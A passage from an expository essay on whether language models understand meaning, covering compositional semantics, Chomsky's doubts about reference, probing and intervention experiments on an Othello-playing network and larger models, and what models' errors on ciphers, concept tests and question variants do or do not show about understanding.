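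Futrell and Mahowald compare formal semantics to Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. The laws were a great achievement, and the discovery of DNA didn't make them false, but it would be odd for biologists to study the laws and ignore DNA. They think linguists can now study content words and composition together, and they point to earlier attempts to do this with vectors. In "Frege in Space", Baroni and colleagues represented some words as vectors and others as operations on vectors. In a toy version, the vector for "lawyer" has one number for dressing like a lawyer (0.9) and another for being qualified (1). The matrix for "fake" keeps the first number and removes the second:

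$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A transitive verb can be treated as an operation with separate places for its subject and object, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get different results. Researchers couldn't build such systems by hand on a large scale. Futrell and Mahowald suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that language models may have learned something similar by themselves.

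Compositionality may be hard to recognise even if a network has it. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) notes that a network may not look compositional but still compute a function with compositional properties. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers do almost perfectly on artificial behavioural tests that put known words into familiar structures, but in earlier experiments they failed almost completely on new structures, such as longer chains of prepositional phrases. Later researchers traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests wrote their logical formulas. When they removed the quirks, the networks did much better.

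People might combine meanings in the way Montague described while a network produces the same conclusions by another method. Futrell and Mahowald therefore go too far when they say that if the structures of formal semantics are central to knowing a language, researchers should be able to find them in any system that knows one. Failing to find Montague's operations in a network wouldn't refute a theory about people, though finding them would be good evidence that they are useful for language.

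### Chomsky's doubts about reference

Chomsky doubts that even human words refer to things, so his view doesn't support critics who object that a model's words don't refer to anything. In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), he points out that someone can say London is so unhappy, ugly and polluted that it should be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away, where it would still be the same city. No ordinary physical object is made up of the residents, the buildings and the air, and remains the same object after being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. Chomsky concludes that people use words to refer to things, but that words don't refer to things by themselves.

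Someone could reply to Chomsky that "London" has several related referents and that context determines which one is meant, but they would still have to explain the sentence about rebuilding London, which uses several of them at once. Chomsky's argument is less persuasive for "Peano", which seems to refer to one man.

If Chomsky is right, even human words lack, on their own, the connection to referents that Harnad requires of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen would also be wrong to say that a model's words can refer whether or not the model itself does. A critic who says that nobody means anything by the model's output can still agree with Chomsky, because Chomsky holds that speakers do the referring.

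Chomsky is surprisingly close to Piantadosi here, though Piantadosi otherwise thinks language models refute him. Like the city that survives demolition, the glass and the flying stamps are meant to show that a concept depends on more than a physical object. But they disagree about where concepts come from. Chomsky thinks concepts depend heavily on what people are born with, while Piantadosi and Hill think a network could learn important parts of them from text.

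### Pictures, conversation and tasks

Developers can try to supply what text leaves out by also training models on other kinds of data, such as pictures. Piantadosi and Hill report that such models match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. A photograph can record details that no writer thought to mention, and unlike a description, it doesn't depend on a writer's beliefs. Most people would say that knowing a word like "lavender" includes being able to pick out the colour.

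But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Developers use recordings from millions of people to train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still have only recordings, and training would reward it for matching them. The example shows that adding more senses doesn't by itself meet their second condition. It is less convincing as a reason to treat the recordings and text alike, because predicting what people are about to see and feel would reward the network for keeping track of nearly everything around them.

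Conversation also lets people correct misunderstandings. When one person says "Meet me at the bank" and the other goes to the river, they find out they meant different places. Transcripts contain many exchanges like this, but a model that learns only from transcripts doesn't have its own mistakes corrected. Human feedback comes closer because people react to what the model itself wrote, though their feedback still depends on what they notice and believe.

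Tasks can remove that dependence. A program passes or fails its tests whatever anyone thinks of the code, and a robot told to put a cup in the sink either does so or doesn't. In their later blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with the robot's movements. At least some of the internal states in these systems survive training because they help bring about the right result in the world. Attaching a language model to a robot body wouldn't have this effect by itself, because the model's states would still have been shaped by text.

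How much a model needs besides text therefore depends on the word. Text may already be enough for "and" and "prime number", and for "Peano" if a model can borrow the name's reference. For "lavender", a model is like Michael's octopus, which needed a little contact with colours before it could pick out the right one. A system that has handled cups has a much stronger claim to represent them than one that has only read about them.

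## What do experiments inside the models show about meaning?

Researchers can also look inside a network to check whether it keeps track of things it has only read about. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the reasoning with a story about the board game Othello. Two people call out their moves as they play. A bird that can't see the board hears many games and starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. The bird may have learned only which calls tend to follow which. Then one of the players finds a grid of two sorts of seeds that exactly matches the current position.

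Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the bird hears the messages but can't see what they are about. Yet the grid is good evidence that the bird has worked out where the discs are. If moving one seed also changes the bird's next call in the way the rules require, the bird is using the grid to choose its moves. The same reasoning applies to a network trained only on symbols. If its internal states match the situation the symbols are about, and it uses those states to make predictions, it has learned more than which symbols follow which.

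### What a probe can show

Researchers can look for a representation of the Othello board inside the network with probes, which they also use to look for grammar. But a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game itself and work out the board from a plain list of moves. In that case, its success would reveal nothing about the network.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, which the network can't have learned, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 93 per cent, while a simpler probe scores 96 and 70. The simpler probe's result is better evidence about the network, because that probe is much less able to memorise labels. Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained network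 to see how accurate it is when the network has learned nothing.

A simple probe can still detect the wrong property. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements. They were evidently detecting something that correlated with truth in the training examples, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

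The network may also carry information it never uses, so researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner suggest extending this test to errors. Suppose a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, and the probe reads the subject as plural. If changing that activity to "singular" corrects the verb, that is good reason to think the model had misrepresented the subject as plural, much as the frog's brain state misrepresented a bee as a fly.

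### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares where players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the colours.

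Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can move. It received no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not just memorised games, because a copy trained without any games that begin with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

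They also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games and used two kinds of probe to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe only adds up weighted values, while a nonlinear one has an extra layer and can compute more complex functions. The table shows the share of squares each probe got wrong at the network layer where it did best. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

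| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did poorly on the untrained network, so most of the board information it found in the trained network came from training, not from the probe's own computation.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by altering its activity until the probe read one square differently. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is Black's turn. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the experimenter changes the network's record of the white disc to black, that move is no longer legal (unless it traps discs in another direction), and a network that relies on the record should stop predicting it.

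Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 positions. If the altered board allowed $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never reach the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These cases are the strongest evidence, because no game in the training data could have shown which moves are legal on such a board.

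### Mine and yours

Because the linear probe had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's record of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probe had been trained to read the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares.

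A little algebra shows why the original linear probe struggled. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m$ and $s$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe with access to these two values computes

$$am + bs + c$$

and answers "black" if the result is positive and "white" if it is negative. For the two black cases, $a + b + c$ and $-a - b + c$ must both be positive, and adding them gives $2c > 0$. For the two white cases, $a - b + c$ and $-a + b + c$ must both be negative, which gives $2c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that information is missing, since the network may divide up the situation differently from the researcher.

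Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more simply, by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors, or 0.02 when they erased a disc using the "empty" direction. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the probing with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of the board.

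### One board or many local rules

These results show that the network has a record of the board and uses it, but not how it produces that record. A person would probably update the whole board after each move using one general rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that follows a much narrower rule. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move, and other units then have to correct it.

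Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. In one layer, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 units well. They then switched off the units whose rules covered one way of making a move legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases where the move was legal in that way, but in only 8 per cent of cases where it was legal for a different reason. The rules therefore matter, but the network often predicted the move well enough without them, so it must have other methods too.

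One of these other methods may not need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and did so more often as the board filled up. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses several methods at the same time.

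A network that follows many local rules might still keep a coherent overall record. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of such a record. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

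Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether a model treats two sequences of moves alike when both lead to the same board. The Othello network trained on random games passed with 0.98 out of 1, but the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. They also had the networks play games in which one move in ten was replaced with another legal move at random. The first network completed 97 per cent of these games without an illegal move, compared with only 5 per cent for the second. Millière and Buckner cite this study as evidence that the Othello network has a "bag of heuristics" instead of a consistent method. The study supports that view for the championship network, but the network trained on random games, which was the one used in the famous intervention experiments, passed the test.

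Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. When they used only the shortest routes, nearly every turn the network predicted was possible, and a linear probe identified the current junction 91 per cent of the time. But the network scored only 0.10 on a test of whether it treated different routes to the same place alike. When they forced random detours at one turn in ten, only 8 per cent of its routes remained valid. A probe can therefore succeed even if the network has no consistent map.

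A 2025 study by some of the same researchers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues), found weaker evidence that networks trained on random Othello games rely on the board. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled games. A network that relied on the board should then give the same answer for any two games that end in the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained network was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the untrained one. When the researchers trained another kind of network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move and lost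 some of the rest.

The interventions are still good evidence that the network trained on random games uses the positions of the discs. But a person who can see a board can also answer new questions about it, such as who has more discs along the edge. The 2025 results suggest that networks don't easily use their record of the board for new tasks. If understanding includes that flexibility, there is reason to say that the Othello network only partly understands the position.

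In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. Interventions are still needed to test whether the network uses this information when it chooses a move, which they leave to future work.

### Colours, directions and beakers

In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, whereas even a long description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. Success with Othello therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recover the situation that ordinary text describes.

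Earlier studies had found simpler kinds of structure in models trained on text. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the internal activity that colour words produce in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with a standard three-dimensional colour space. According to Li and colleagues, Abdou's team found a geometric connection between the two. The match was in the relations between colours, such as orange lying closer to red than to blue. Michael imagined the octopus learning relations of this kind before it climbed onto the island.

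Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could connect such a structure to a world. They described small grids in text and gave the models a few examples of what a word like "left" meant there. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply some related words that the examples hadn't covered, such as "right", but smaller models struggled. This fits Michael's suggestion that a learner with the right structure needs only a little outside help to connect its words to things, although the world in this experiment was itself text.

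Following a text also requires keeping track of changes. In a 2021 study, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used short stories in which someone pours, mixes and drains coloured liquids in beakers. They looked for the current state of each beaker in the internal activity of two language models, and found that editing this activity changed how the models continued the story. They describe the state as "at least weakly encoded", a much weaker result than the one for Othello.

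Later work has found more exact mechanisms. Suppose a text says that Ana has the key and Ben has the map. A model could represent both people and both objects correctly and still mix up who has what. Millière and Buckner report that language models solve some problems of this kind by adding the same internal tag to a person and to that person's object. They also describe a network that learned to follow chains of assignments in computer programs, such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b". It first used shortcuts that depended on particular variables and values, and later developed a general procedure for passing a value along the chain.

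A language model can still represent a situation inconsistently even when it answers questions about it correctly. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and asked whether further statements were compatible with each. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike in only 21 per cent of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

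### Shared concepts and planned rhymes

The grammatical representations that Futrell and Mahowald cite generalise across languages, and there is similar evidence for representations of meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They approximated its computations with a second network whose units, called features, are easier to label. They traced which features led to an answer, then checked their account by changing activity in the original model.

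Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the computation was the same in all three languages, with shared features representing smallness and the request for an opposite. Other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with ones for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.

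"Small", "petit" and "小" have no letters or sounds in common, so a feature that responds to all three doesn't represent any one word's form. But this doesn't show that the feature refers to small things, because the three words also occur in similar contexts in their languages, and a learner could group them for that reason alone. The result is best seen as support for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that models learn the roles of concepts.

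Another of their experiments tested whether the model looks ahead when it chooses each word. Given a first line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to that word, although it didn't rhyme.

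Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that the Othello network looks ahead in this way. They think this matters because some researchers say that a real model of the world should let a system work through possible futures before it acts. Planning a rhyme is a small example of looking ahead. Rhyme is a matter of form, but the plan also affected meaning, because the words before "rabbit" had to make sense with it. The experiment also shows that a system that produces one word at a time can select a later word in advance.

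These examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

### Turning activity into words

Newer methods try to translate a network's activity into language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. A researcher can then ask about any property without training a new probe for each one. The trained models could sometimes recover facts the other model had learned in further training, even though those facts didn't appear in the text it was processing.

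The old problem with probes is worse here because the translator is itself a language model and can fill in details from its training. If it detects only that the text is about Paris, it may add the Eiffel Tower and some tourists because they are likely. Researchers therefore need to check whether the description is right about details the translator couldn't have filled in this way, and whether changing the activity it describes changes the behavior of the model being studied. Without such checks, a translation like "the model is thinking about a rabbit" is only a hypothesis to test, and is weaker evidence than an intervention whose effect researchers predicted in advance.

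### What a sceptic can accept

Bender and Koller argued that nobody can learn a relation from data about only one side of it. The Othello network was trained only on moves, yet it recovered much of the board's structure. A sceptic can accept this and still say that the network's states don't refer to a board. If people played another game by turning over tiles on a floor according to the same rules, and wrote down their moves in the same notation, the records would be identical and would produce an identical network. Nothing inside that network could therefore make its states about discs rather than tiles.

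Someone who thinks that history fixes reference can answer that the network learned from records of Othello and not of the other game. This answer works better for the championship network, which was trained on games that people had played. A computer program generated the random games, so there were no discs for the states of the network trained on them to refer to. At most, those states are about positions in the program. Oddly, the network that records the board more accurately has the weaker historical link to real boards.

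Sceptics do have to give up the claim that a system trained on form can only store patterns of form. The interventions on impossible boards refute it for one small network, and the experiments on shared concepts and planned rhymes make it implausible for large ones. People who think a word's meaning is its role among other concepts will see these results as direct evidence that models learn meaning. For those who think meaning requires reference, the results show at most that a model has something that could be connected to the world.

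Probes can't show whether a model has conscious experience, for a different reason. Researchers train a probe on examples for which they already know the right answer. They can look up the colour of a disc or who has the key, but nobody has a set of network states correctly labelled as conscious or unconscious.

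## Do the models' errors show that they do not understand?

Wrong answers are much easier to identify than conscious states, and many critics argue from them. They rely especially on mistakes in questions that barely differ from ones the models get right:

1. Someone who understands how to do a task can also do trivial variants of it.
2. Language models fail on trivial variants of tasks they do well.
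3. Therefore, the models don't understand those tasks, and their successes come from imitating text.

Searle's argument didn't depend on mistakes, since the answers from his Chinese room are perfect. This argument does, so better models can weaken it.

### Ciphers and common sentences

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with every letter shifted by 13, and it decoded the sentence correctly. When they shifted the same sentence by 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Anyone who can count back 13 letters can count back 12, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text.

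McCoy and colleagues had predicted failures like this from the way models learn. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) They expected models to favour answers that are probable as text, even in tasks with only one right answer. Bayes' rule shows how that could happen:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto p(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times p(\text{answer})$$

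Suppose a network has worked out the letters imperfectly, so that the coded text favours the right answer over a wrong one by 50 to 1. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text, the network will still favour the wrong answer by 20 to 1. GPT-4's answer about the apocalypse is consistent with this. Its first four words have the right lengths and "not" is correct, so the model had apparently used some of the coded text.

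"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of coded messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97 per cent for probable answers to 53 per cent for improbable ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

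*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats some of these tests with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare task on which earlier models had done much worse than when using first letters. But on ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

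Some well-known failures have since nearly disappeared. In a letter-counting test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models were right 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a lot of it. The two Claude models made no mistakes either way. But differences can remain even when accuracy is high. On an acronym task, o1 was about equally accurate on the common and rare versions but used far more reasoning steps for the rare one.

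### Knowing the definition

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it then recognised that they didn't. The researchers named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, settlements that are only façades.

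Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write their own and edit others. For concepts they had defined correctly, they got 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks wrong. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The published figure for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing, which would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1.

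The argument behind the experiment is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Let an interpretation $f$ label every possible example as valid or invalid, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ contain all the interpretations people have. A set of questions $S$ is enough to test a person if

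$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \implies \ f = f^*$$

A model whose interpretation lies outside $\mathcal{F}_h$ could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept. This is a good reason not to assume that a model can use a concept just because it can define it.

The models' mistakes may not have been as inhuman as Mancoridis and colleagues suggest. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but reported no human scores. Their judgement is convincing for rhymes, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one in iambic pentameter. The models also had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and a reader who can define the bias might well disagree with the experts who labelled the posts.

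The definition also doesn't allow for slips, such as a teacher's careless mistake at the blackboard. It gives each learner one fixed label per example, so a single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, and the teacher would count as not understanding the subject.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate query whether it was an example. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04, so such contradictions are not inevitable in language models. But DeepSeek-R1 still got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, which shows that a model can give consistent answers and still misapply a concept.

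### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence. The Google researchers wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. They then wrote close variants of these questions, making 136 groups of four. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group.

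Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five best models averaged 86 per cent on this measure.

This measure is deliberately strict. If a model gets one question right in five of its six attempts, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

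$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

One wrong answer out of 24 therefore cuts the score for the whole group to a third.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Someone who miscounts the mugs in a picture may still understand the question, so most of the wrong answers are weak evidence about whether the models understand language. The nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent for consistency on groups without images, compared with 64 to 89 per cent on groups with images.

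A smaller set of errors supports the critics better. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. GPT-4's line about the apocalypse was a similar mistake, because in both cases the model produced likely text rather than what the input required.

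Many of the failures seem tied to particular questions, rather than being random slips or signs of a missing ability. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake in a group, it usually got the other three questions right on all six attempts. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that question, and 11 to the other three combined. An error like this is a little like being fooled by an optical illusion, in that it can be very common without showing that the underlying ability is missing.

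### People fail on variants too

Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly without a calculator. The best models did better on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. If a person had a 90.8 per cent chance of getting each of four variants right, and the errors were independent, they would get all four right only 68 per cent of the time.

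Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested more directly whether people can handle trivial variants. They gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday situations and a choice of two endings. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns it on, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but people often still choose "warmer".

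Overall, people were right 71 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and justified them. In an earlier study by Lupyan, many people who correctly judged 798 to be even also said it was "less even" than 400.

The first step of the critics' argument would therefore imply that most people don't understand stoves, so it is false as it stands. A critic could revise it to say that people's errors are of a different kind. Kelly and colleagues found some support for this, since the types of question that were hardest for people tended to be the easiest for models. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. Studdiford and Lupyan, by contrast,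 found that people and models had trouble with many of the same scenarios, although GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which were more accurate than people, resembled them less. But even a completely inhuman pattern of errors would show only that a model works differently from people, and the model could still understand the questions it gets right.

### Excusing a machine

Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance lets linguists say that people who lose track of a long sentence still know the grammar. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) propose applying this distinction to machines. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't assume a machine knows things as people do. They argue that researchers often warn that a model may succeed without competence but rarely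 consider that it may fail despite having it.

Models sometimes make errors because of how they are tested. In one study, people did better than language models at subject-verb agreement in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

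Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars: "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps, it preferred "jars". With more steps, it switched to "glow sticks", although its weights hadn't changed. Memorised answers can also hide an ability. Some networks trained on a form of addition develop a general method but keep making mistakes until they lose the answers they memorised earlier.

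If models have competence, researchers need to say where to find it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking at the probabilities a model assigns to strings and treating its answers to prompts as performance. This works well for grammar, where older models' probabilities revealed knowledge that their answers didn't, but badly for ciphers, where models prefer a common sentence to the right one because they assign the common one a higher probability.

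The distinction could also excuse any failure. To prevent that, a defender should name the obstacle in advance and predict what will happen without it. The claim that memory limits people's handling of nested clauses passes this test, since people do better with pencil and paper. The evidence is mixed for the claim that models need more time to reason. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks. Lack of reasoning time therefore explains most of the model's mistakes with symbols, but few of its mistakes with pictures.

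### How "rakibo" became "ranker"

A failure in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) shows how a tester could tell a lack of knowledge from a slip in applying it. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh", in which each letter was shifted by three. The right answer is a pair of nonsense words, "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o produced a correct chain of reasoning and then answered "ranker zlmqwe". It got every letter of the second word right but turned the first into an English word that also starts with "ra".

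This looks like a slip towards probable text, but a single answer can't establish that. The table lists some further tests.

| Test | If the model lacks the method | If it slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question many times | Nearly always wrong | Often right |
| Try other nonsense words and other shifts | Many letters wrong throughout | Most letters right, with errors that tend to form real words |
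| Ask for one letter per line | Little improvement | Large improvement |
| Ask it to encode "ranker" and compare | Misses the mismatch | Gets "udqnhu" and rejects its answer |

The tester should also count correct letters, not only correct messages. If a model gets each letter right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will decode a 12-letter message perfectly 78 per cent of the time but a 50-letter message only 36 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the 36 per cent score might conclude that the model hadn't learned how the cipher works.

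With an open model, researchers could look for the correct letters in the network's internal activity and then suppress whatever favours "ranker". If the output changed to "rakibo", the network had worked out the right answer and overridden it. The tests might also show that the model decodes almost everything correctly but turns "rakibo" into "ranker" every time. That would be a stable, isolated failure like those Kelly and colleagues found, and it would fit neither column of the table well.

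### Tests made for people

Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to this way of testing models because linguists designed their traditional tests to reveal human competence, and models don't acquire language by the same mechanisms as humans. Like Kodner and colleagues, Callegari and Simonsen compare models to aeroplanes, which don't fly the way birds do. They accept tests of what models do, but say researchers shouldn't use tests of human competence to draw similar conclusions about models.

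*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that scores on psychological and educational tests may not mean the same thing outside the particular human population on which researchers calibrated the tests. For example, someone who can multiply six-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other kinds of mathematics too, but a pocket calculator that can do the same isn't.

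If this objection is right and such tests can't reveal a model's competence, they can't reveal its absence either, and the argument from errors loses much of its evidence. A developer could use the same objection to dismiss any embarrassing result. Callegari and Simonsen also say that models have no competence in the human sense, but on their own view they have to base this claim on how models learn, not on test scores.

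A better question is how far a conclusion goes beyond the test. A model that repeatedly fails to decode new messages is bad at decoding messages, and we can establish that without data from people. But inferring from a medical exam that a model would make a good doctor assumes a link between exam answers and other abilities, which researchers have established only for people. Mancoridis and colleagues' results are a good reason to distrust such links in models, even if the results exaggerate how strange the models' errors are.

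### Understanding by degrees

The argument from errors assumes that a system either understands or does not. Chen and colleagues start from the more ordinary idea that understanding comes in degrees, and that someone understands a subject better the more they appreciate how its parts are connected. If so, errors can show how far a system's understanding extends.

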